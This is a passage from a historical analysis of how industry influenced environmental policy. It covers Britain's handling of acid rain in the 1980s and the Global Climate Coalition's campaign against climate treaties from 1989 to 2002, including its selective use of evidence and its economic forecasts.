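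The government objected to the club's 1980 baseline. Thatcher (1987) told a correspondent that Britain had cut its sulphur emissions by over 40 per cent since 1970, more than the club required. This was a fair point about justice between countries and did not depend on doubting the science. Measured from 1980, however, emissions had fallen by only about 20 per cent, from 4.7 million tonnes to a provisional 3.74 million in 1986. Since 1984 the government had aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s. It therefore accepted the size of the cut, but refused a legal obligation to make it and a deadline about six years earlier than its own.

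The European Community's draft directive on large combustion plants was harder to avoid, because a directive binds every member state once the Council of Ministers adopts it. West Germany had opposed controls until 1982, when the public became alarmed about dying forests. In 1983 it passed a strict law for its own plants, and German companies, facing the cost, pressed for the same rules across the Community. That December the European Commission proposed that every member state cut sulphur dioxide by 60 per cent, and nitrogen oxides and dust by 40 per cent, by 1995.

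Equal percentage cuts would have cost some countries much more than others. France was moving to nuclear power and expected its emissions to fall sharply anyway. In Britain, large combustion plants produced 76 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, and most were too new to close. Environmental directives needed a unanimous vote at the time, so Britain could block this one alone.

Ramus reports that critics accused Britain of demanding scientific proof in order to stall. But the demand also reflected British officials' principle that countries should cut pollution only enough to bring it below the critical load, the most that soil and water can absorb without damage. The Germans wanted every plant to use the best available technology unless the cost was excessive. Scandinavian environmentalists also accepted the idea of critical loads, but estimated that it required cuts of 75 to 80 per cent. The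 British principle therefore favoured delay only until someone had measured the loads.

### The briefing at Chequers

On Sunday 27 May 1984 Margaret Thatcher and four other ministers met scientists at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, to prepare for decisions on the directive and the club. Five days earlier she had told Parliament that the relationship between power station emissions and the damage attributed to acid rain was "uncertain", according to Hansard (1984). She had also cited a study that the CEGB and the coal board were funding.

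Robin Nicholson, the government's chief scientific adviser, sent Margaret Thatcher the programme and a covering note (Nicholson, 1984, *Presentation on Acid Deposition*). He was one of five presenters, who had about ten minutes each, and he covered the sources of emissions and the control of vehicle exhausts. John Mason, a former head of the Meteorological Office, covered the chemistry of the air. Hermann Bondi, chairman of the Natural Environment Research Council, covered lakes and streams, and Martin Holdgate, chief scientist at the Department of the Environment, covered forests. Peter Chester, who directed the CEGB's research laboratories, was to explain how power stations could reduce their emissions. Walter Marshall, the CEGB's chairman, also attended, but nobody came from Norway, Sweden or Germany.

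Nicholson advised Thatcher to keep the discussion on science and technology at first, because Marshall might use the occasion "to present the CEGB view". The board's slides suggest that he was right to expect advocacy. Chester's subject was equipment, but the slides that follow his programme also cover crops, fish and forests, which the organisers had mostly given to others. The slides are unsigned but almost certainly the board's, because on one the CEGB offers money for further research.

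The first of these slides had the caption "A little bit of sulphur does you good!" above a graph of how winter barley responds to sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. Another compared measured ryegrass yields with a "widely quoted" OECD assumption about the losses sulphur dioxide causes. Sulphur is a plant nutrient, so the claim was plausible at the low concentrations found in the countryside. It also mattered for the directive, because the Commission had justified its draft with a cost-benefit analysis that Nicholson described as widely criticised. But the complaint from Norway and Sweden was about lakes, so the claim had no bearing on it.

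The board plotted Norwegian lakes by the calcium and sulphate in their water, and marked which had good fish stocks and which had none. It concluded that fish need calcium as well as low acidity, which is correct and supports adding lime to the lakes. But this does not rule out harm from power stations, because lakes with little calcium are the kind that acid from sulphur can ruin. The board's slide on forests made a stronger case. Swedish scientists had told a conference in 1972 that they could find no cause except acidification for a decline in tree growth, but a second conference ten years later failed to confirm the decline. The board added that the dieback seen in southern Sweden in 1983 had followed one of the driest summers for a century.

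The board's cost figures look honest, and they were far more careful than the American campaign letter of 1986. The board estimated that flue gas desulphurisation would cost £135 million to £160 million for a 2,000 megawatt station, which could supply roughly two million people, and would use 50 to 75 megawatts of the station's output. To meet the draft directive's 60 per cent cut in sulphur emissions by 1995, Britain would have to invest £1.4 billion and then spend £350 million a year. A 30 per cent cut would need £600 million and then £140 million a year. By 1988 officials put the cost at about £220 million per station, so the board's estimate was, if anything, too low.

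The same slides suggest that Britain could have joined the club. The board calculated that fitting FGD to existing power stations could remove 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year by 1995, or 32 per cent of Britain's 1980 emissions. In its programme, the board said only that it would prepare for FGD "if necessary". It was spending about £50 million over three years, partly on newer ways of burning coal that it did not expect to use before 2000.

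Nicholson wrote down beforehand what he expected ministers to conclude. They would find the acidification of lakes "fairly well understood", and would see lime as a fairly effective local treatment and lower emissions from power stations and vehicles as the long-term solution. They would think FGD effective but expensive, and would expect the CEGB and the coal board to develop something more cost-effective. They would see dying forests as a poorly understood problem, probably caused mainly by vehicles, and would see a danger of "very expensive, ineffective panic measures".

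The government's own adviser did not seriously doubt the link between sulphur and acid lakes. Thatcher's statement to Parliament had treated lakes and forests together, so the real uncertainty about forests made the whole subject look unsettled. She made it three days before the date on Nicholson's note, so the note does not prove she knew that the evidence on lakes was stronger. It does make any later use of the same argument about lakes harder to defend. Rothschild goes further, writing that British officials and industry scientists in these years described the research dishonestly. The Chequers slides fit a milder charge, that true findings were used selectively. That year ministers accepted the aim of a 30 per cent cut but ordered no flue-gas desulphurisation (FGD).

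### The Surface Waters Acidification Programme

The study Thatcher had mentioned was the Surface Waters Acidification Programme (SWAP), which Marshall proposed in the spring of 1983. Mason, who was also treasurer of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recalled in *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991) that Marshall knew critics would distrust even sound work from the CEGB's own laboratories. Marshall therefore offered to pay for a five-year investigation that the Royal Society would control. The CEGB could not interfere once both sides had agreed its objectives, scope and scale.

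The Royal Society ran the programme with the Norwegian and Swedish academies and launched it in September 1983. The CEGB and the coal board gave £5 million, according to Hansard (1986). (An abstract for the project on lake sediments, *Royal Society Water Acidification Project (SWAP) Palaeolimnology Programme*, gives £500,000, which looks like a missing zero.)

The academies accepted four questions: what besides acidity determines whether a lake in southern Scandinavia has fish, which features of the surrounding land keep its water fit for them, how far acid deposition was damaging those features, and how a given reduction in man-made sulphur would affect the water and the fish. A government deciding how much to cut would most need an answer to the fourth.

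A 1986 review of British fresh water found that only six of 75 sets of acidity data gave firm evidence of an increase, largely because scientists had collected most of the data for other purposes. SWAP's researchers therefore studied lake mud. Diatoms, microscopic algae with glassy shells, settle in layers on the lake bed. Different species tolerate different acidity, so the shells in each layer show how acid the lake was when the layer formed. The managers asked for work that would also test rival explanations of acidification in all three countries. Like the CFC producers' search for chlorine monoxide, this work could have produced evidence against its sponsors.

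The results went against the board's commercial interest. By June 1988 the Department of the Environment could report that sulphur was falling on the sensitive soils of Norway and Britain at about twice the rate they could tolerate in the long run. The Surface Waters Acidification Programme (SWAP) was an important part of the research behind this finding, and its final results came out in 1990.

Rothschild nonetheless calls the offer a scientific "bribe" to the Scandinavians, meant to postpone the industry's spending on expensive equipment. The timing supports her view. The five-year programme began in 1983 and would end in 1988, and before it had produced any results Thatcher was citing it as a reason to wait. The board also had a say in the research questions. It stressed in capitals on its slide that none of them concerned forests, though it offered to fund an extension if the academies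 wanted one.

Marshall's critics and defenders can both be right, because the critics describe why he may have funded the research and the defenders describe what the scientists did with the money. Mason, who admired the quality of the CEGB's research, was not a neutral witness to the programme, since he had helped to create it. But Marshall gave control of the programme to academies in the two countries that were accusing him, and the cigarette companies never gave their critics anything comparable. Ministers caused the delay by treating unfinished research as a reason not to act on what Nicholson already considered well understood.

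### Three power stations

Marshall wrote to Thatcher about acid rain in July 1986. That summer, before a meeting with Norway's new prime minister, she wrote to him about what the archive catalogue calls "new evidence on acid rain". Both letters appear in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2014). A cabinet committee discussed acid rain on 10 September. The next day Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, announced that the government had decided in principle to let the Central Electricity Generating Board fit flue-gas desulphurisation to three large power stations totalling 6,000 megawatts. New stations would have to use low-acid technology.

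According to Longhurst and colleagues, the programme would cost £600 million, plus £180 million to replace the capacity that the equipment used up, and would cut Britain's sulphur emissions by 14 per cent. Waldegrave told Parliament that by 1997 it would lower total sulphur deposition in Scandinavia by only 1 to 2 per cent (Hansard, 1986). His figure is about right for Norway, where Britain accounted for 12 to 13 per cent of the deposition, since 14 per cent of that share is a little under 2 per cent.

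Ministers gave rising demand for electricity as their main public reason. Emissions had started to climb again with economic growth, and without FGD the government might miss its own 30 per cent target. Two years later, officials wrote privately that the effects on Norwegian lakes and soils had been "a prominent consideration". The timing suggests that diplomacy also played a part, because Thatcher was visiting Norway that week. *The Guardian* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Move to Curb Acid Rain Fails to Ease PM's Path".

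Scientific evidence also played a part in the CEGB's decision. Ramus dates Britain's first acceptance of that evidence to 1986, when the CEGB recommended the equipment, and Marshall later wrote that the programme reflected "our developing understanding of the science". SWAP was only half finished, but its early findings may have contributed, as may the work of the board's own laboratories. The CEGB had agreed to a voluntary programme, not a binding international control, so its change of position was smaller than the one DuPont made in the same month.

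### The directive of 1988

In June 1988 West Germany, then chairing the Council of Ministers, tried to finish the directive. It wanted Britain to cut sulphur dioxide from existing large plants by 70 per cent by 2003. Marshall's response showed how limited the change was. In a letter to Ridley, held in a Treasury file of that month, he wrote that the science justified only the three stations, now priced at £660 million. The German terms would add £1.1 billion, partly to equip plants with less than ten years of life left, which he called "an economically absurd proposition". Most of the letter was about money, and he warned that new obligations would lower the price of the industry, which the government was preparing to sell.

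Ridley wanted a deal. His department had concluded that most of Britain's acid waters would recover if total sulphur deposition halved, and that a 70 per cent cut at large plants would roughly achieve this. Britain had insisted on critical loads, and its own scientists' estimates of them now implied a cut that matched the German demand. Ridley also argued that investors would fear an unsettled directive more than a settled one, and that passing on the cost would raise electricity prices by no more than half a per cent.

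Other ministers did not dispute the science. Peter Morrison, an energy minister, doubted that another £1 billion or so was worth spending. The chancellor, Nigel Lawson, called Ridley's proposal "a complete nonsense" and thought Britain had already done more than enough. The government's financial advisers reported that the directive would reduce the proceeds of the sale but would probably not prevent it.

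The Council agreed on the directive on 17 June and formally adopted it in November. Britain's final targets for existing large plants, measured against 1980 levels, were milder than Ridley had told colleagues to expect.

| Deadline | Cut expected under Britain's existing plans | German opening demand | Target agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 21 to 22 per cent | 26 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 1998 | 39 to 41 per cent | 46 per cent | 40 per cent |
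| 2003 | 45 to 49 per cent | 70 per cent | 60 per cent |

For its first ten years, the directive required almost nothing beyond the 1986 programme. The main addition was a further cut of 11 to 15 percentage points by 2003. The government told Parliament that this could mean equipping three more stations (Hansard, 1988), which would double the programme. Ridley's officials had thought Germany unlikely to accept 60 per cent by 2003. The Commission had first asked for 60 per cent by 1995, but its draft had counted new plants as well as old ones. Five years of negotiation therefore gave Britain eight more years to make a slightly easier cut.

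Britain met the early targets without much of the equipment its ministers had argued over. After the government sold the industry in 1990, the new companies closed old coal stations and built gas-fired ones, which were cheaper to run and emitted almost no sulphur. By 1993 Britain's large plants were emitting only 76 per cent of what the national plan allowed. In 1995 about 6,000 megawatts of capacity had FGD, the amount promised in 1986. Drax, the largest station, sometimes ran with its FGD switched off so that it could sell electricity more cheaply.

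## The Global Climate Coalition, 1989 to 2002

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) set up the Global Climate Coalition, a trade association, in June 1989 as a project of its air quality task force. In July, sixteen months after DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, W. Ross Stevens III of DuPont testified to Congress for the coalition. The coalition held that the evidence of harm from climate change was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, that the United States should not act alone, and that industry scientists should take part in any research.

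*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the coalition to two events. In the summer of 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told Congress that human activity was probably already warming the planet. The Montreal Protocol had also just imposed mandatory cuts on the chemical industry, and the coalition's members wanted to avoid similar cuts for carbon dioxide.

### Members and money

The coalition began with 16 organisations, had 43 by July 1989 and peaked at 79 in June 1991. It then varied between 45 and 70 until 2000. Electric utilities made up about 22 per cent of the membership on average, and coal, steel and railway companies another 22 per cent. Oil and gas companies made up 15 per cent, and chemical and transport companies 12 per cent each. Several members, including the Southern Company, Peabody and the Edison Electric Institute, had fought acid rain controls.

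The oil industry had a larger role than the member count suggests. The American Petroleum Institute (API), its trade association, represented all the major oil companies in the coalition from the start. The coalition's first chairman came from Phillips Petroleum, and William O'Keefe, a senior API executive, took over the operating committee in 1994 and later ran the whole coalition. Brulle concludes that nobody knows how power was distributed within the coalition.

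Members funded the coalition through dues, which in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 a company. Its income rose from just over $400,000 that year to $1.7 million in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. It recorded total spending of $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001. Brulle took his figures from the coalition's tax filings. *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, a profile on DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate policy, is therefore wrong to state that the coalition was not a registered nonprofit and so escaped public scrutiny.

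The utilities' research institute had planned to spend about twenty times as much on acid rain. But the coalition's accounts cover only part of the campaign. NAM paid the coalition's expenses before 1994, API commissioned many of the best-known cost studies, and the advertisements against Kyoto had a separate budget larger than the coalition's total recorded spending. Members also gave $63 million to American politicians between 1989 and 1999, though they had many reasons besides climate policy.

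### What the history rests on

Brulle, a sociologist at Brown University, used earlier books and articles, 842 press mentions, the files of the Climate Investigations Center, NAM's archives, the coalition's 18 appearances before Congress, its tax documents, and interviews. The coalition's dates, finances and public statements are therefore well documented. Its internal workings are less so, because he had only four interview transcripts, which nobody else can check because he promised anonymity.

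The internal papers emerged incidentally, in the exchange of documents before trial, when car dealers and manufacturers sued to stop states from limiting greenhouse gases from cars. They cover the science committee much better than the board, and Brulle admits that little is known about what most of the seven committees did. He could not establish whether the coalition paid the scientists it quoted. There is a funding application from S. Fred Singer, the physicist who wrote the sceptical appendix to the Nierenberg panel's report on acid rain, but no record that the coalition paid him.

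Two of the main sources are also openly hostile to the coalition. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019) calls the coalition a vehicle of "denial" throughout, and Brulle told Grist that his paper could help lawsuits to hold companies liable for climate damage. This is a reason to read the documents more closely than the summaries of them, though it does not make the documents less genuine.

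### Rio and the voluntary plan, 1991 to 1993

Negotiations on a climate convention began in February 1991. The coalition became a separate organisation that autumn, partly because only recognised nonprofit bodies could attend the UN conference at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. By then it had settled on three arguments: the science was too uncertain, cuts would cost too much, and developing countries had to accept limits as well.

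The third argument, perhaps the shrewdest, was that developing countries had to participate in any limits. It did not dispute the science. Those countries had produced little of the carbon dioxide in the air and were not going to accept limits in 1992, so the coalition could support international action in principle and still rule out a binding treaty.

The day before the IPCC presented its 1992 update, the coalition held a press conference with Singer and Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia. They argued that there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. The coalition also distributed a video, *The Greening of Planet Earth*, about how extra carbon dioxide would improve harvests. According to an article republished by Global Policy Forum, the Western Fuels Association, a coal group, had paid $250,000 for the video, and the coalition sent it to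 more than 1,000 American journalists. Plants do grow faster with more carbon dioxide if they have enough water and nutrients, so the video presented a true finding selectively, much as the CEGB had done with its slide on sulphur and winter barley.

The convention that governments signed at Rio contained no binding cuts. The coalition was satisfied enough to urge the Senate to approve it, and the Senate did so in October 1992. President George H. W. Bush's administration had demanded a treaty without limits, so the coalition was lobbying for what its own government already wanted.

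After Bill Clinton was elected in November 1992, the coalition feared that the national plan required by the convention would include mandatory limits. It hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had led the pesticide industry's response to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in the 1960s. It also testified or submitted statements to Congress four times in 1993. In October the administration published a plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition told its sponsor, NAM, that it had played a "pivotal role", though it had an interest in claiming success. The Senate had also just blocked Clinton's proposed energy tax after a separate campaign by API and its allies, and that defeat probably discouraged the White House from trying again.

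### Berlin and Madrid, 1995

The first conference of the parties to the convention met in Berlin in the spring of 1995. Just before it opened, the coalition circulated a report it had sponsored from the forecasting company AccuWeather, which found no increase in severe weather. The federal government's National Climatic Data Center had published contrary findings. The coalition sent 25 delegates to argue against mandatory limits, but governments adopted the Berlin Mandate, an agreement to negotiate "quantified" limits with deadlines. These negotiations led to the Kyoto Protocol.

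The coalition suffered its next defeat in November, when delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to settle the scientific part of the IPCC's second report. The hardest chapter was the eighth, on whether scientists could yet detect human influence on the climate. Its lead author was Ben Santer, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

Critics such as Michaels had correctly pointed out that the models did not fit the temperature record. Models that included only carbon dioxide produced about 1°C of warming over the century, but the measured warming was about half a degree. They also warmed the northern hemisphere more than the southern. Modellers then added sulphate particles, which come from the same sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. The particles reflect sunlight and cool the industrial regions of the north. Models that included both carbon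 dioxide and sulphates matched the observed pattern much better, and the match improved over time. A brighter sun could not explain the pattern, because it would have warmed the stratosphere, which was cooling.

Three quarters of the crucial paragraph in the report's summary covered uncertainties, before the conclusion that "the balance of evidence suggests" a "discernible human influence on global ...". *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes how the delegates reached this conclusion at a meeting that Schneider, a Stanford climate scientist, attended. Several countries objected, most of them oil exporters or developing countries, and Kenya's delegate proposed dropping the chapter. The chair invited the objectors to work through the text with its authors. The Kenyan delegate attended about half of the session, decided that the process was honest, and told the full meeting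 that he now supported the chapter.

Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody to the drafting session. According to Edwards and Schneider, Saudi delegates often raised objections soon after receiving notes from the coalition's representative. This is the best evidence that the coalition worked with oil-exporting states, and it comes from one eyewitness, who disagreed with the coalition. It suggests that they cooperated in the meeting room, but it does not show that the coalition shaped Saudi policy, since Saudi Arabia had its own reasons to oppose the finding.

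Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, reports that David Montgomery, an economist working for API, presented his forecasts at a 1997 meeting of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Singer and representatives of Exxon and British Petroleum also spoke there.

### The draft primer

In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, drafted a guide to climate science for members. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, from the Climate Investigations Center's online archive, quotes his statement that the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions on the climate are "well established and cannot be denied".

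He then went through what he called the contrarian theories, which attributed warming to natural causes or predicted very little of it. He thought they raised interesting questions but did "not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model". He judged the work of Michaels and of Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT, "not convincing".

The coalition's public bulletin for the same month cited both Michaels and Lindzen and presented natural warming as the more likely explanation. In January 1996 the science committee met at the Southern Company's Washington offices, with attendees including people from Mobil, API, Duke Power and Western Fuels. According to the minutes, held by Climate Files, the committee removed the section on contrarian theories from the primer. The version the committee approved described claims that humans had already had a significant impact on the climate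 as "unsubstantiated", according to the Climate Investigations Center. That November, in an overview of its position, the coalition attributed "most, if not all" of the observed warming to a natural trend that had begun about 400 years earlier.

In the passages quoted from him, Bernstein called the physics established and the *potential* impact undeniable. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that anyone had yet detected the impact, so his view is compatible with the committee's final wording, although that wording was a minority view after Madrid. Brulle goes further than these passages when he writes that the coalition's own scientists had told it that human-driven climate change was an established fact. People often overstate the episode in this way.

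*The New York Times* made a similar mistake. In April 2009 its reporter Andrew Revkin wrote on the front page that the coalition had ignored its scientists and publicly disputed what they had told it. A reader then pointed out a later version of the coalition's public "backgrounder", which was distributed in 1998 and may have existed by 1995. It accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and disputed only how fast and how much. SEJournal reports that the paper published a correction and that Revkin called the error his worst misstep in 26 years. He maintained that the removal of Bernstein's critique was still news, but conceded that his main example of "public doublespeak" was not valid.

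The draft shows that at least one of the coalition's leading scientists had examined the contrarian theories and found them unconvincing. Members' representatives discussed his critique at a meeting, but the coalition went on promoting the theories and their proponents without mentioning it, which was at the very least a selective use of evidence.

The draft does not establish whether the board or most member companies had read it, or why the committee cut the section. Colleagues who honestly disagreed with Bernstein may have outvoted him, though no rebuttal of his critique is known. The draft also does not show that members expected severe warming, because Bernstein wrote mostly about whether the theories were sound.

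O'Keefe's 1997 article in *The Washington Post*, rather than the primer, is the closest match to the kind of contradiction that the D.C. Circuit looked for in the tobacco case. He wrote that the IPCC's latest report clearly stated that scientists could not yet distinguish any human-induced change from natural variation. The report's best-known sentence referred to a "discernible human influence", and the coalition knew about it because its science committee had complained to the State Department about it the year before. O'Keefe was therefore wrong about a published text that his own organisation had studied closely. This does not settle whether he personally knew he was wrong, the question the tobacco judges would have asked.

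### The attack on Chapter 8

In May 1996, weeks before the second conference of the parties, the coalition sent reporters a paper titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'?". It accused the chapter's authors of removing expressions of doubt from the text after governments had accepted it at Madrid. The trade paper *Energy Daily* published the charges on 22 May. On 12 June Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, repeated them in *The Wall Street Journal* and wrote that he had never witnessed a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not attended the meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing.

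Santer had changed the chapter after the Madrid meeting. He and about 40 colleagues replied that reviewers and governments, including the US government, had asked for the changes, and that IPCC rules required authors to respond. He had deleted a closing summary because no other chapter had one, and a co-chairman of the working group had authorised the revision.

Edwards and Schneider checked the IPCC's rules and found them less clear than either side claimed. Governments "approve" the short summary line by line, after which nobody may alter it. They only "accept" a full chapter, which means they trust its authors to have dealt properly with comments. The rules did not say when an accepted chapter became final, so they neither allowed nor prohibited Santer's changes. Edwards and Schneider concluded that the coalition's reading of the rules was a smokescreen, though not completely implausible,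 and that the IPCC should tighten its rules. Schneider had signed Santer's letter, which makes the concession to the coalition more credible.

The charge of political motive was much weaker. None of the 96 governments represented at Madrid supported it. A *Nature* editorial called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, though it said the edits may have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's overall conclusion. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, called the allegations "completely unjustified".

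The attack also contradicted the coalition's usual position. An internal paper by its science committee recommended quoting the full chapters instead of the summaries, because the chapters were rigorously peer reviewed and the summaries were negotiated by governments. Chapter 8 had gone through that review. About six dozen scientists had debated it for hours at a meeting in North Carolina in July 1995, and hundreds more had commented on later drafts.

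The coalition also pressed its case directly. It met American officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997, and the State Department asked for its views before the July 1996 conference in Geneva. At the conference, 28 people registered as its delegates. The Climate Investigations Center counted another 17 people from member companies, including all three members of the science committee who attended, wearing the badges of eight other organisations. The Center regards this as concealment. The badges alone don't prove that, because companies commonly belong to several associations, but other delegates would have had trouble telling how many of the business groups were part of the same campaign.

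The conference still endorsed the report. On 17 July Tim Wirth, who as a senator had helped to launch emissions trading for sulphur and was now an under-secretary of state, announced that the United States would support a "realistic but binding target". He quoted the IPCC's report at length. An IPCC official later told Brulle that the coalition's effort had been "totally ineffective". The official is anonymous and had an interest in saying so, but as far as governments were concerned, the sequence of events supports the remark. But Santer spent most of a summer answering the charges instead of doing research. BP left the coalition that October, the first of a series of departures.

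The coalition also sought to question links between warming and disease. In September 1996 an Exxon scientist, Dennis Devlin, briefed its science committee on how to do this and suggested finding "scientific leaders" with "diverse" views. The committee looked for a spokesman with "a medical degree and some reputation" and apparently found none. It then commissioned a paper from the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank that Mobil's foundation already supported, and obtained editorial discretion over the text. In 1997 the council published a report on the same subject and disclosed no industry funding. This was probably the commissioned paper, but the Climate Investigations Center has not found the final version of that paper to confirm it.

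### Counting the costs and not the benefits

The coalition had used economic arguments from the beginning. Its first commissioned study, in July 1989, forecast that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 per cent for industry and 15 per cent for households. Later it sponsored work by several consulting firms and promoted studies that others had paid for. The most influential studies came from Charles River Associates, where Montgomery led the work, and API paid for most of these.

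Franta, a historian who interviewed one of the economists, explains how the 1997 model of a climate treaty worked. The economists projected that without any policy, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60 per cent by 2030. They compared this with a path on which the treaty cut emissions to 1990 levels, or 10 per cent below them, by 2010. The model then raised the price of energy until people used little enough to close the gap between the two paths, and converted the higher price into lost output and jobs.

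Cleaner energy entered the model only when the price reached a ceiling. The economists assumed that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in a more optimistic case. They left out any benefit from less warming or cleaner air. In an earlier study, from 1991, Montgomery estimated that the benefits would be zero before 2100 and never more than 0.5 per cent of national income after that. Franta found little evidence for this estimate.

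Paul Bernstein (not Mobil's Lenny Bernstein), a co-author of the 1997 study, told Franta that he stood by its cost analysis but regretted not being able to tell "the whole story". He thought such models were good for comparing two ways of reaching the same target but no use for deciding whether to have a target. He also thought API knew in advance that the models would show a cost.

Government forecasts were sometimes higher and sometimes much lower.

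| Year | Measure | Industry-funded forecast | Government forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A 20 per cent cut in emissions | Tax of $200 a ton of carbon | Tax of $500 a ton (Energy Department) |
| 1997 | The proposed treaty | About twice the government's figure | Clinton administration |
| 1998 | The Kyoto Protocol | $100 billion a year | About a tenth of that (Clinton administration) |
| 1998 | The administration's climate plan | Up to $120 billion | $7 billion to $12 billion (White House) |

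The 1991 figures show that API's economists were not simply inventing high numbers, although the Energy Department then belonged to an administration that opposed cuts. The low White House figure of 1998 was not neutral either, because it assumed that American companies could buy cheap reductions abroad, including from developing countries that had accepted no limits. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much trading the treaty would allow, and each side chose the assumption that suited it.

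Forecasts of what the Kyoto limits would cost the United States can't be compared with actual costs, as the sulphur forecasts of the 1980s eventually could, because the country never applied the limits. But one assumption in the Kyoto forecasts has clearly failed, since new wind and solar plants in many countries now produce electricity more cheaply than new coal plants.

The people who quoted the studies introduced more inaccuracies than the economists had. In a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, O'Keefe cited Charles River Associates as forecasting that national output would fall by 2 per cent in the late 1990s, but Montgomery had forecast a fall of 1.7 per cent by 2020. O'Keefe also called the firm an economics research organisation without mentioning that API had paid it.

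### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

After Wirth's announcement in Geneva, the coalition concentrated on the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. O'Keefe later recalled weekly meetings with members of Congress. The coalition worked with Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who had resisted acid rain controls, to build support for a resolution on the coming treaty.

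On 25 July 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel Resolution by 95 votes to 0. It stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that required emissions cuts from rich countries without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force. But the Berlin Mandate had already exempted developing countries from new commitments, so the senators were rejecting the terms of the negotiations, which ended in Kyoto about five months later.

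Hagel introduced the resolution with figures from Charles River Associates. He told the Senate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1 per cent a year, rising to 3 per cent. In a newspaper advertisement, Mobil gave the study's result as a loss of $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030. The 2010 loss is about 1 per cent of that year's output, whereas losing one percentage point of growth every year for twenty years would leave the economy about 18 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Hagel did not mention who had paid for the study or that it left out the benefits of limiting emissions.

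He also put into the record an article by Singer that denied there was a scientific consensus. But the resolution dealt with fairness and cost, so a senator who fully accepted the IPCC's findings could vote for it. This is surely partly why nobody voted against it.

### Kyoto and the American withdrawal

In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations formed the Global Climate Information Project to advertise against the treaty. The coalition's recorded income was too small to cover the project's $13 million budget, though press reports often attribute the whole sum to it. The campaign's main slogan was "It's not global and it won't work", and it also told viewers that Americans would pay 50 cents more per gallon of gasoline.

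No government had proposed a 50-cent gasoline tax. The figure matches the low end of the Charles River Associates range, $200 a ton of carbon. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 2.4 kilograms of carbon, so that price would add about 48 cents a gallon. The advertisers had presented one model's estimate of a carbon price as a fact about the treaty.

The coalition also organised supporters outside Washington. In an internal memo that *Mother Jones* obtained in December 1997, coalition organiser Susan Moya listed "grassroots" contacts in the states who could speak to reporters. They included Texas Citizens for a Sound Economy, part of a group founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, and a drivers' group that carmakers had set up. Moya denied that such a network existed, but two of the groups confirmed that they belonged to it. The drivers' group was a front group like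 Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain.

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that month. Rich countries were to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels by 2012, and developing countries had no targets. O'Keefe called it "a terrible deal" and promised to defeat it. In June 1998 the coalition circulated a study it had commissioned from the forecasting firm WEFA, which put the cost to a family of four at $2,700. It also tried to raise money for a second round of advertising, but its members thought the Senate had already settled the matter. "The appetite just wasn't there for it," a former official told Brulle.

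The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. The treaty appeared dead, and shareholders and campaigners were pressing companies to leave the coalition, which lost most of its large oil and car companies. In March 2000 it limited its membership to trade associations.

President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. That June, Paula Dobriansky, an under-secretary of state, met with the coalition, and officials prepared a line for her to deliver: "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Officials write such notes to please their guests, so the line is some evidence that the coalition influenced the decision, but it doesn't show how much.

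The coalition announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded. It wrote in its closing statement that it had "served its purpose" because the administration was about to adopt a climate policy based on new technology, without mandatory limits.

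## Which tactics delayed agreements

The Global Climate Coalition claimed success when it disbanded. Brulle reports that its public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison's company, also boasted in promotional material that the coalition had "successfully turned the tide on press coverage" of climate science. Such firms write this material to win clients, and the treaty's fate does not prove them right, because a government may reject a treaty for its own reasons. To judge a campaign's effect, researchers need to work out how it could have changed a decision and what the government would probably have done without it.

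### How true findings mislead

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of the tobacco companies' method. Scientists in the model choose between two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time, but not whether action B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Scientists who favour B try it, publish every result and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Policy makers run no trials and see results from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those in which B did badly, all of them genuine.

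Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that A is a harmful product and B is a safer rival that does the job 60 per cent of the time. A reader knows only that B's true rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. Every success makes 60 per cent one and a half times as likely relative to 40 per cent, and every failure does the reverse:

odds after = odds before × 1.5^(successes − failures)

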